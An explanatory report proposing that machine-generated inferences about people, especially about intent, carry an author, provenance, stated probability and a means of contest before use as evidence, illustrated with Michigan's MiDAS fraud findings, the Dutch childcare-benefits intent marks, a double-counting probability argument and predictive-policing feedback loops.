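# Attributable inference: requiring an author and a confidence on machine judgements about people before they are used as evidence

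## What the requirement asks, and the terms it uses

Attributable inference is a proposed rule for institutions that use software to draw conclusions about people. Under the rule, nobody in the institution may treat such a conclusion as evidence until it carries the name of a person responsible for it, a record of where it came from and a stated probability that it is correct. The rule covers conclusions about things nobody has observed, such as why a claimant left a figure off a form, whether a borrower means to repay or what a suspect was planning. Once such a conclusion enters a file, people easily lose track of where it came from. A program makes an estimate, an official acts on it, and the next official sees only the action and assumes there was good reason for it.

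"Attributable inference" is not a settled term in law, computing or philosophy. The rule combines practices from data protection law, intelligence analysis, evidence law, data engineering and the theory of testimony, the branch of philosophy about when a person may believe something because someone else says it.

### One case note

Take an invented example. A benefits agency uses software to compare what claimants declare with what their employers report. For one claimant, the program writes a line into the file: "claimant deliberately withheld income". A caseworker reads the line and stops the payment. Four different things have now happened:

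- An observation: two income figures differ. The employer reported £1,450 for March and the claimant declared £1,150.
- An inference: the difference was deliberate.
- A decision: stop the payment.
- A record of the decision: an entry in the file that payment stopped on 9 April because of withheld income.

An inference about a person is a conclusion that nobody observed but that a person or program derived from other data. The case note combines the observation and the inference, and deleting "deliberately" would not separate them, because "withheld" also implies that the claimant knew about the £300 and chose not to report it. The claimant may have done so, but the file would contain the same two numbers if the employer had reported a bonus a month before paying it, or if the claimant had entered take-home pay on a form that required the gross figure.

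Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly separates inference from decision. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026), gives the example of an insurer whose software reads drivers' social media posts, classes the drivers as safe or unsafe and turns the class into a risk score. Producing the score is profiling, and using it to set the premium without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. The legal distinction may end up less clear, because the ICO wants "decision" to cover conclusions as well as outcomes, according to the law firm Wiggin in *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. On that reading, the case note might itself be a decision. The four items above use the narrower sense, in which a decision is something the agency does to the claimant.

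A record of a decision can be accurate even if the decision was mistaken. The ICO gives the example of an employer that dismisses an employee for alleged misconduct. A tribunal later finds the dismissal unfair and reinstates the employee, who wants every mention of misconduct deleted. The ICO says the record of the dismissal remains accurate, because the dismissal happened, but the employer should add the tribunal's finding. Similarly, someone who opens the benefits file a year later learns for certain that the payment stopped, but learns nothing about the claimant's motive beyond the two figures the program had in April.

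### Evidence, probability and responsibility

Evidence is information that should change how probable a claim is for someone deciding on it. Rule 401 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence sets nearly the same test, counting evidence as relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable than it would be without the evidence. This report's definition includes "for someone deciding on it" because information that a caseworker has already taken into account should not change that caseworker's estimate again.

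How much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 claimants the agency checks have deliberately concealed income. The two figures differ for 12 of those 20 (some hidden income never passes through a payroll) and for 8 of the other 80, where somebody made a mistake. A mismatch then has a probability of 12/20, or 0.6, if the claimant deliberately concealed income and 8/80, or 0.1, if not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6. Multiplying the odds before the comparison by this ratio gives the odds after a mismatch. The odds of deliberate concealment rise from 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Counting the claimants gives the same answer, since 20 have mismatched figures and 12 of those deliberately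 concealed income. If the ratio were 1, the odds would not change, and the mismatch would not be evidence for or against deliberate concealment.

That 60% is the judgement's confidence, the stated probability that it is correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove correct. If the program is well calibrated and marks a hundred notes at 60%, about sixty of those claimants should turn out to have acted deliberately. Calibration differs from accuracy, the figure a vendor is likely to quote. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) shows how accuracy can mislead, using the example of an inbox in which 90% of messages are spam. A filter that marks everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless. In the benefits example, a program that cleared every claimant would be right 80 times in 100 but would find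 no cases of concealment.

"Confidence" here means the probability given for a judgement, such as 60%, and the number of cases behind that figure is part of the provenance. American intelligence analysts use the word differently. The ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, separates how likely an event is from how much the analyst trusts the basis for that estimate, and uses "confidence" for the second. It ties words of likelihood to percentages ("likely" covers 55 to 80%) and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. In that usage, a 60% estimate based on thousands of closed cases would differ in confidence from a 60% estimate based on twenty.

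Provenance is the record of what a judgement was derived from, how and when it was derived, and who was responsible for it. The web standards body W3C has a standard for such records, described in *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013). The paper defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which can be used to assess the data's quality or trustworthiness. The standard's data model, *Prov-dm*, has separate components for the derivation of one item from another and for the agents responsible. For the case note, the derivation would lead back to one payroll return and one declaration.

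The author of a judgement is the identifiable person or body that must give reasons for it, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The program wrote the case note, but it is not the author in this sense because nobody can summon it to a hearing or make it repay the claimant. The author has to be a caseworker, a manager, the agency or perhaps the supplier.

### What must accompany the note

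With these terms the requirement is short. Before anyone relies on the case note, it must come with:

1. who answers for it;
2. what data it came from;
3. what process produced it, and when;
4. how probable it is to be right;
5. how the claimant can contest it, and how its author would withdraw it.

Rewritten to meet the list, the note might read:

In an example note, the observation is that the employer reported earnings of £1,450 for March and the claimant declared £1,150. The inference is that the claimant left out £300 deliberately, with a probability of 60%. The sources are the payroll return of 5 April and the claimant's declaration of 31 March. Nobody has yet asked the claimant about the difference. The process was a run of the income-matching program, version 4.2, on 8 April. The estimate is based on 2,000 closed cases with a similar gap, and no caseworker has changed the wording.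 The author is Helen Price, team leader for income compliance, on behalf of the agency. To contest the note, the claimant may reply to the team leader, who must file the reply beside it. If the team leader withdraws the note, every office that received it must be told.

The new version runs to more than a hundred words where the original had four, which is a burden in an office with thousands of files. It also shows that nobody had asked the claimant, which the original left out. It does not settle the case. An agency that works to a more-likely-than-not standard could still penalise the claimant at 60%, and would then be wrong in four such cases out of ten. The requirement covers what information must accompany a judgement, and leaves the threshold for acting on it to whoever sets the penalty.

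The rule is a condition of use, which means a judgement cannot be used in a decision until someone has met stated requirements, whereas a notice only informs people. For example, if a note lacked an author, a caseworker could not use it to stop a payment, however plausible it looked.

### Which practices supply the parts

The ICO's guidance on statistical accuracy comes closest to covering the whole list. Organisations should mark the outputs of AI systems in their records as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts", and should record the provenance of the data and the system that generated the inference. If the data or the system later proves faulty, they should record that too, and the person concerned may ask them to add information that counters the inference. But the ICO treats accuracy mainly as a property of a system, so the guidance doesn't require each inference to have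 its own probability, or a particular person to be accountable for it. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

For human opinions, the ICO's guidance on accurate records requires an organisation to make clear that an opinion is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. It adds that the opinion's weight will probably depend on how experienced and reliable that person is and what they based it on. The guidance exempts credit scores from this rule on the ground that they come from statistical analysis and contain no subjective opinion. "Claimant deliberately withheld income" fits neither category well, because a statistical process produced it but it reads like the opinion of a caseworker who has met the claimant.

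European police law covers judgements that pass from one office to another. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) requires member states to have their authorities distinguish, as far as possible, data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. When authorities send data, they must also, as far as possible, include information that helps the recipient judge how reliable the data are. If the data prove incorrect, they must tell the recipient without delay. The last line of the rewritten note borrows from Article 7.

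The right to contest is set out most fully in legal scholarship. Wachter and Mittelstadt's 2019 paper *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* argued that European data protection law gives people some control over the data that go into an inference but very little over the inference itself. It proposed that organisations justify high-risk inferences in advance, by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. Advance justification covers a kind of inference, such as inferring deliberate concealment from income mismatches. The case note needs more than that, because a sound method can still be wrong about this claimant.

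The idea of a stated probability comes from intelligence analysis, where a well-known failure showed the need for one. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly express their uncertainties. The ODNI directive also requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and the first two items in the benefits file differ in the same way.

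Courts have the most experience with conditions of use, but their rules assume a human witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the American federal rules, said that an AI process "cannot be cross-examined". Its redrafted Rule 707 would apply to AI output offered without an expert witness. The party offering the output would have to show sufficient data and a reliable method, which would ordinarily require an expert anyway, and give the other side notice. In May 2026 the committee postponed the rule for further study. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract that appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, that no American rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

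### Why motive and intent are the central examples

Software infers many things about people, and some of those inferences are easy to check. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, describes how researchers gave the language model GPT-4 a Reddit post about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre common in Melbourne, and the model correctly inferred that the writer was in Melbourne. A record of the writer's address would confirm or refute that. No similar record would show why a claimant left £300 off a form. The claimant's explanation and a pattern of earlier omissions are both evidence, but somebody still has to infer the motive from them.

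Courts accept this, with conditions. Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using a person's other acts to argue that they have a bad character and are therefore guilty. It allows the same acts as proof of motive, intent or absence of mistake, but a prosecutor who wants to use them must first give the defence a written statement of the purpose and the reasoning behind it. A benefits file usually contains no such statement of reasoning.

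In many benefit systems, an honest mistake means repaying the money, while a deliberate one also brings a fine, disqualification or prosecution. The adverb in the case note may therefore do the claimant more harm than losing the £300, much as software findings of fraud did to unemployment claimants in Michigan. The adverb is also the hardest part to test. The ICO warns that where no ground truth is attainable, a system can look highly accurate while it reproduces the average view of the people who labelled its data. If earlier caseworkers were too quick to see deceit, a program trained on their files would repeat their error and still score well when tested against those files.

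### Three questions about the requirement

In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Karl Hopkins, a British practitioner with a background in policing and safeguarding, describes how an inference usually becomes evidence. Once a summary is in the file, the next reviewer tends to start from it and does not go back to the source. Hesitation in the original can be rewritten as confident administrative prose without a single false statement. The danger is double counting, or treating two items as independent evidence when one was derived from the other. A second official double counts by weighing both the income mismatch and the stopped payment.

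An origin label marks a judgement as made by a machine, and a confidence label gives, in numbers or words, how likely the judgement is to be correct. Either label can be uninformative. A figure of 60% that nobody has checked against outcomes only makes a guess look like a measurement. Hopkins objects that logging the use of AI is not enough if nobody can later tell the machine's wording from the reviewer's. He would keep the original draft and every correction to it, because staff who quietly fix a bad tool's output also hide how bad the tool is.

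Reliance is how far a person's decision follows a machine's output, whether or not the output is right. People may rely on a judgement just as much when it is labelled. A caseworker with forty files to close by Friday may read "probability 60%" beside the word "deliberately" and still stop the payment, as they would have without the label.

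## How software findings of fraud became evidence in Michigan and the Netherlands

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program decide whether people had deliberately cheated it. The program, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), issued tens of thousands of findings much like the invented case note, and other offices collected money based on them. Claimants later sued, and officials who ran those offices had to testify about what they did with the findings they received.

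### How a wage record became a finding of intent

A fraud investigation typically began in one of two ways, according to Judge Batchelder, who summarised the trial court's record in a partial dissent from the 2023 appeal ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. Sometimes a former employer objected to a claim, and the agency accepted the objection without question. In other cases MiDAS compared someone's benefits with their taxable income for the quarter. A quarterly total does not show which weeks the person worked, so the program assumed equal pay in each of the 13 weeks. In Batchelder's example, a woman draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would count $100 of earnings against each week of January and treat her benefits for that month as improper.

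The invented benefits office began with two real figures, but the woman in this example earned nothing in January, so the discrepancy was itself an inference. In his 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan equated this "income spreading" with falsified evidence. CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project, had recommended the method for cases where the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible earnings figures.

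MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire about "possible ineligibility or disqualification". The word "fraud" did not appear on it. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and the program ignored the answer "no". The second was why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. A logic tree, which is a fixed set of if-then rules, turned the choice into a finding:

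| Reply to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Fraud |
| Someone else reported for me, or filed my claim for me | Fraud |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |
| One of four answers describing a mistake, such as reporting net pay instead of gross | Repayment, but no fraud |
| "Other" | The case leaves the automatic process |

Claimants could add a statement and evidence, but the program ignored both unless they had ticked "Other". The US Department of Labor later established that most of the automatic fraud findings were against people who had never replied.

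Silence is evidence of fraud only if cheats are more likely than honest people to leave the letter unanswered. The agency searched back six years, so many of the people it wrote to had stopped claiming, and it used whatever address was in its database. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and many others never left the agency. People who never received a letter could not answer it whether or not they had cheated, so for them the likelihood ratio was exactly 1 and silence was not evidence of fraud. Ticking "I needed the money" was not much better evidence, since an honest person who had lost a job could tick it truthfully.

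When the rules produced a finding of fraud, MiDAS mailed three letters in separate envelopes. One told claimants that they had "intentionally misled and/or concealed information" to obtain benefits. They had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest at 1% a month. In an example from Batchelder's dissent, the program finds fraud in $400 of benefits paid four years earlier, and the claimant owes $3,232: the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest. Claimants had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

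MiDAS applied rules that people had written, whereas a modern risk-scoring model learns from data. The offices that received its findings did not see those rules. They saw that the agency had found fraud, and a finding from a learned model would have looked the same in their files. A learned model would also have been harder to check. Anyone who had looked up the MiDAS logic tree in 2014 could have seen that an unreturned form counted as fraud, but a large statistical model contains no such rule to look up.

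### What the next offices did with a finding

After the 30 days, the file went to the restitution and collections team. MiDAS did much of the collecting too, mailing monthly notices, setting up payment plans and starting tax intercepts, in which the state takes a debtor's tax refund. Debra Singleton, who led the collection unit, testified that she had never helped decide whether a claim was fraudulent. Her unit was not responsible for whether a finding was right, and she had no power to stop a collection. If debtors phoned with questions about the finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. State auditors later found that the agency had left unanswered more than 90% of calls to the number on its fraud letters.

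The clearest example of a finding becoming evidence comes from the bankruptcy unit. A bankruptcy court can cancel a person's debts, but a creditor who alleges fraud can ask it not to. When someone with a fraud finding filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the US procedure for liquidating a debtor's assets, the unit prepared a file for the state attorney general's office unless the person had already paid a standard settlement. Lawyers there decided whether to contest the cancellation. The unit's manager, Doris Mitchell, testified that her staff assembled these files without reviewing the documents in them. The unit had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. Mitchell had no training in assessing fraud and did not know that the agency had automated the findings.

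Such a file could be accurate in every line and still give a lawyer no more evidence of the claimant's intentions than MiDAS had, which in most cases was an unreturned form.

Singleton and Mitchell were defendants when they gave this testimony, and knowing nothing about the findings helped their defence. Lawson dismissed the claims against both, so no jury tested what they said. But their account fits the system the state had ordered. The tender document, which CSG drafted, required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

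The findings also had consequences outside the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, learned of a $34,475 debt from her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Kristen Mendyk found out about a $32,758 debt when she claimed benefits again three years later, after the agency had taken her tax refunds and part of her wages. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that other claimants lost homes to foreclosure or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. A landlord running a credit check was even less likely than the bankruptcy unit to discover how the debt arose.

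The name of Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by". She had the final say over the forms, but neither she nor anyone else had judged the individual case. Michigan law required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and Lawson held that MiDAS was clearly not such a representative.

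Responsibility was just as hard to establish elsewhere. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that nobody acted on his advice. It is unclear from the record whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, argued that it was not liable because the program was not a "person" under the civil rights statute, although an earlier appeal panel had already answered that "MiDAS did not create itself".

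Claimants who managed to appeal went into their hearings without knowing the agency's reasons. Batchelder's dissent describes hearings at which MiDAS was inaccessible and there were no paper copies, so claimants did not know which accusations to answer. At some point the agency began sending its reasons privately to the administrative judges. When some judges raised concerns, the agency took those judges off fraud appeals.

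### How many findings were wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to *State review*, a December 2016 report by the radio station Michigan Public. A state review of 22,427 automated findings concluded that 93% of them, or roughly 20,900, involved no fraud. Batchelder, who gives the size of the review, adds that the 93% figure has since come into question. According to the state's evidence in the lawsuit, MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud adjudications. The plaintiffs argued that at least half were wrong.

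Later accounts often apply the 93% figure to all the findings, though it covers only 22,427 of them and the rate may differ for the rest. The law professor Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, applies it to more than 60,000 findings, and both Kohl and Carr write that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) also gives the 40,000 figure, but as the number of residents whose cases staff were reviewing, about 50,000 cases in all. The figure may therefore be a count of people under review, some of whom had committed fraud.

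The notices presented intent as an established fact, which was badly overconfident on any of these figures. If the review was right, a calibrated confidence for the findings it covered would have been 7%. If the plaintiffs' lower estimate is right for the whole set, it would have been at most 50%. A caseworker who saw "probability 50%" on a fraud notice would at least have had a reason to ask how the agency knew.

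### The federal objection, the settlement and the appeal

Moffett-Massey had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. On 4 September a Labor Department official wrote to her that the agency had to investigate fully and let the claimant rebut the allegations before any finding of fraud, and that an automated system could not make the determination. She replied a week later that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the practice had violated federal law. Geskey, who had earlier objected to the decision trees, drafted the agency's response defending automation. Trained staff at the agency now investigate and decide every fraud case.

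By December 2016 Michigan had repaid $5.4 million, while the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement of a separate lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. Kohl, who has represented claimants, writes that the agency still treats findings as final if nobody protested within 30 days, even when the claimant never received the letter, and that it has continued to take wages and tax refunds on that basis.

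Four claimants, including Cahoo, had sued the supervisors Moffett-Massey and Geskey personally, and in June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the two officials by two votes to one. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote for the majority in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. American officials are immune from such suits unless they violated a right that existing law had clearly established. The four claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS found fraud, and they lost money only months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. The majority knew of no earlier case that made such notices clearly inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices were unconstitutional, and it was not asked to rule on whether automated findings were legal. On policy, it agreed with the critics that a program should not make fraud findings that require assessing a claimant's intent.

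The majority of the judges called a MiDAS finding an internal red flag that marked people for further review, but Judge Batchelder called it a final decision that the claimant could only try to reverse. The majority may be right about the law, because claimants did have a right of appeal, but the testimony about the agency's practice favours Batchelder. If a claimant did not protest in time, the file went to collections, where nobody was responsible for checking the finding.

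### The Dutch mark for intent

The Dutch tax authority made a similar judgement about intent during the childcare benefits affair, which brought down the government in 2021. It wrongly demanded that parents repay childcare allowance. It marked some of these parents' files "opzet/grove schuld", meaning intent or gross negligence. Someone who later reads the label cannot tell whether officials thought the parent had lied or had been very careless.

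Officials considered the mark when a parent who owed money asked for a personal payment plan or a debt settlement. The size of the debt became the main test. Until early 2016, staff at the national collection centre assessed each childcare debt above €1,500 for intent or gross negligence. In February 2016, to clear a backlog, the centre planned to apply the mark to every childcare debt above €3,000 a year without further checks. Parents who owed less would get a payment plan.

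A large debt is weak evidence of intent, and Dutch policy made it weaker. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes an "all or nothing" approach, under which an error could cost a parent the whole allowance. The amount owed depended heavily on how much childcare a family had used, so an innocent mistake could easily put a parent over the threshold. Unlike in Michigan, a rule like this needs no software. The tax authority also used risk profiles that included nationality, but the committee treated those separately.

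Hakkenes (2026) explains in the newspaper report *Toeslagenouders opnieuw slachtoffer* that parents with the mark could not arrange a payment plan and did not qualify for debt relief if the repayments ruined them. *Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP*, a report on the thresholds, uses the term "stricter treatment" for cases where a payment plan met the criteria but was refused because of a mark the benefits office had attached. Parents also asked for out-of-court debt settlement, which is in principle required before a person may apply for statutory debt settlement.

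Nearly all the marks were unjustified, as Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of compensation, confirmed in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). She gave no percentage, but Hakkenes puts the number of parents wrongly marked in the thousands.

Parents can now claim compensation for a wrongful mark, so they need to know whether they had one and why. Dienst Toeslagen's internal memo *Onderliggende stukken O/GS* (September 2025) discusses a case in which a parent's representative asked for the documents behind the assessment. The office that decides on compensation did not have them. Under an internal working agreement, the payments and collections department withheld whatever documents it had, and the memo warns that this conflicts with the legal duty to disclose the documents on which decisions rest. Palmen's letter confirms that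 the agreement was to share only whether a mark existed. Much like Michigan's bankruptcy unit, the compensation office had a conclusion about a person but no means of judging whether it was right.

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Palmen called the memo an unfinished discussion paper and wrote that staff had instructions to supply further documents on request but had not applied them consistently. In Vlottes and Eerenberg's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, her successor denied that officials had ever deliberately withheld documents. Lawyers for the parents told de Kruif, in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, that they did not get the underlying documents even when they explicitly asked for them.

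The courts have partly sided with the government. According to the official *Tijdlijn Opzet/Grove Schuld* (2026), a court in The Hague ruled in October 2025 that the collection centre's underlying documents were not part of the case file in that dispute. Days later the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the centre's statement that it had found no mark, with a description of its search, as enough to refuse a claim. In December the Council held that parents must prove they had applied for a payment plan. The rulings make it harder to call the practice plainly unlawful, but a parent who disputes a "no" must prove something from years ago, when the best evidence may be in the government's files.

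### Which items were missing

| Item | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the judgement | Missing in substance. The director's name was on the forms, but no person had judged the case. | Missing. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee found that no leading politician or official took responsibility for the affair. |
| What data it came from | Partly missing. Notices named the employer and the benefit period, but claimants went to hearings without the agency's file. | Missing for the compensation office, which learned only "yes" or "no". |
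| What process produced it, and when | The letters had dates, but the head of the bankruptcy unit did not know that a program made the findings. | Missing. The tax authority later had to reconstruct the thresholds it had used. |
| How probable it is to be right | Missing | Missing |
| How to contest or withdraw it | Partly present. Claimants had 30 days to protest, but many letters never reached them, and the agency kept collecting on findings nobody had protested. | Weak. Parents could go to court, but the committee concluded that for years they never had a chance. The government's operation to compensate them started in 2020. |

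## Why acting on an unrecorded inference counts the same evidence twice

Michigan's bankruptcy unit passed on fraud findings that were mostly based on unreturned forms. A lawyer who received such a finding and also knew about the unreturned form might have thought there were two reasons to suspect the debtor, when there was only one. A short proof in probability theory shows that the finding adds no evidence beyond the unreturned form, and the proof applies whether a person or a machine drew the conclusion.

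### The independence result

Let H be a claim about a person, for example that a claimant concealed income deliberately. Let E be the data, such as two income figures that differ, and let I be a conclusion that a program computed from E alone. Then:

P(H | E, I) = P(H | E)

The left side is the probability of the claim for someone who has both the data and the conclusion. The right side is its probability for someone who has only the data. They are equal because anyone with the data could run the program and get the same conclusion, so hearing it gives them no new information. The likelihood ratio leads to the same answer. Among claimants with the same pair of figures, the program writes "deliberate" as often for honest people as for dishonest ones, because the figures are its only input:

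P(I | E, H) / P(I | E, not H) = 1

The result still holds if the program gives different answers on different runs, as a language model may, as long as the variation is unrelated to what the claimant intended.

Philosophers say that E "screens off" I. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson, 2009) gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt only because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there, the prints add no evidence of guilt.

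Weatherson then asks how much evidence people have once they have made a judgement. Other people can reasonably treat the judgement as evidence. The person who made it would be double counting if they added it to the data behind it, but would also be wrong to ignore the data. Weatherson argues that it is a mistake to let the judgement replace the data. An office that files the finding and discards the figures is in effect doing this. The formula above instead avoids double counting by treating the judgement as redundant given the data.

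### From 5% to 77%

Suppose an agency checks 2,000 claimants, of whom 100, or 5%, have deliberately concealed income. Their income figures differ in 40 of those 100 cases, and in 190 of the 1,900 cases where the claimant was honest. The likelihood ratio of a mismatch is therefore 0.4/0.1, or 4. The program flags every mismatch, and the agency stops payment on every flag. An official who reads one of these files and treats each entry as a separate clue multiplies the odds by 4 three times:

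| What the official has counted | Odds of intent | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The mismatch | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| The mismatch and the flag | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| The mismatch, the flag and the stopped payment | 64 to 19 | 77% |

Only the 17% is justified, because 40 of the 230 claimants with mismatched figures concealed income deliberately. All 230 were flagged and all 230 lost their payments, so neither fact changes that share. An official who believed the 77% would expect about 177 deliberate cases. If the agency requires intent to be more likely than not before it imposes a penalty, that official would penalise all 230 claimants when the evidence supports penalising none.

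The same calculation is easier to check with logarithms. *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems?* (Henrion, 1986) describes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a weight that people can add up on a "ledger sheet", with evidence for a claim on one side and evidence against it on the other. The official in the example has entered the same piece of evidence on the ledger three times.

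Henrion's example is the Chernobyl disaster. Someone hears on the radio that the accident may have killed several thousand people, and doubts it. Then other radio and television stations and the newspapers report the same thing, and the listener starts to believe it. Two days later the listener learns that every report came from one wire story, based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview, and doubts it again. Henrion thought that most people handle this kind of reasoning well, while none of the better-known inference programs of the time could tell independent sources from dependent ones. But the listener could correct the mistake only after learning where the reports came from, and an official with a benefits file may never learn where its contents came from.

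### When a conclusion is evidence

The independence result applies to readers who already have the data. A reader who receives only the flag should treat it as evidence. In the example, the program flags 40% of deliberate concealers and 10% of honest claimants, so a reader who has never seen the income figures should also arrive at 17%. But that reader needs both rates, which the flag alone doesn't provide. Unless someone has measured them and recorded which program produced the flag, the reader can only guess how much weight to give it.

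A flag can also be informative to a reader who has seen the figures, if the program used other data too. Suppose a better program also uses each employer's record of late reporting. Of the 230 mismatched cases, it flags 30 of the 40 deliberate ones and 38 of the 190 honest ones. The probability of intent is then 30 in 68, or 44%, among flagged claimants, compared with 17% across all mismatched cases.

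The supplier would probably test the program on all 2,000 claimants and report that it flags 30% of concealers and 2% of honest people, a likelihood ratio of 15. A caseworker who had already counted the mismatch might then multiply the odds by 15 and reach 76%, although the right answer is still 44%. The 15 already includes the effect of the mismatch, because the program flags only people who have one. To avoid the error, the caseworker has to know which data the program used as well as how accurate it is.

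Training data raise a similar problem. A model trained on thousands of closed cases may estimate more accurately than a new caseworker how often a mismatch means deceit. If the caseworker guessed 50% and a well-tested model gives 17%, the caseworker should probably adopt the 17%. Combining the two figures as if they were independent would count the mismatch twice.

### How an action hides the inference behind it

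A flag looks like a program's output, but a sanction looks like an event because the agency did stop the payment on 9 April. If a caseworker interviewed the claimant first, and would have dropped the case after a convincing answer, the stopped payment is evidence of what happened in the interview. But if the agency stops payment on every flag, the stopped payment adds no evidence beyond the flag. The entry in the file may be identical in both cases.

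The entry can then become data for another program. If the agency trains a model on past cases and uses "sanctioned" to stand for "dishonest", the model will repeat the agency's past mistakes, and testing it on the same files won't reveal them.

A sanction can also lead an agency to check someone more often. Suppose an honest claimant has a 10% chance of a mismatch at each check. If the agency checks monthly instead of yearly because of a past sanction, the claimant's chance of at least one mismatch in a year rises from 10% to 72%, assuming the results are independent. The agency will find that people with a sanction on file have far more mismatches, and may conclude that it was right to watch them. Each mismatch is a real observation, unlike a flag counted twice, but the number found depends partly on the agency's earlier suspicion.

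### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Police forces have had this problem with software that predicts where crime will occur. PredPol, a system that Los Angeles and other American cities adopted, used a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains, the model suits earthquakes because seismographs detect them wherever they happen, whereas police officers find crime only where they go.

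In 2016 Lum and Isaac simulated PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves why this can happen, using an urn of coloured balls. The balls stand for recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random to decide where the only patrol officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

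If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of each colour in the urn is random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour were there at the start. An accident of old records can therefore permanently skew the patrols away from an even split. The result is worse if the rates differ even slightly. With a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11% chance in B, the officer eventually goes only to B, because visits to B add slightly more balls, which lead to more visits to B. The data doesn't correct this because an unvisited area adds no balls.

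Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop, since people can call the police from areas without patrols. Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland data, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn model sent all patrols there when it used only crimes that officers found. When residents' reports counted equally with officers' discoveries, the error was much smaller, and the paper's formula gives a share of about 60%. That figure rests on the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

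If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B before updating the forecast. It should keep residents' reports. This cancels the effect of the patrols, and in the simulations the forecasts moved towards the true rates, although PredPol's remained noisy. The department could do this without changing the software, but only if it had recorded where officers went and whether an officer or a resident reported each incident.

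A later paper, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found a similar feedback loop in ordinary hot-spots policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers to places with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spots policing over the simulated period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

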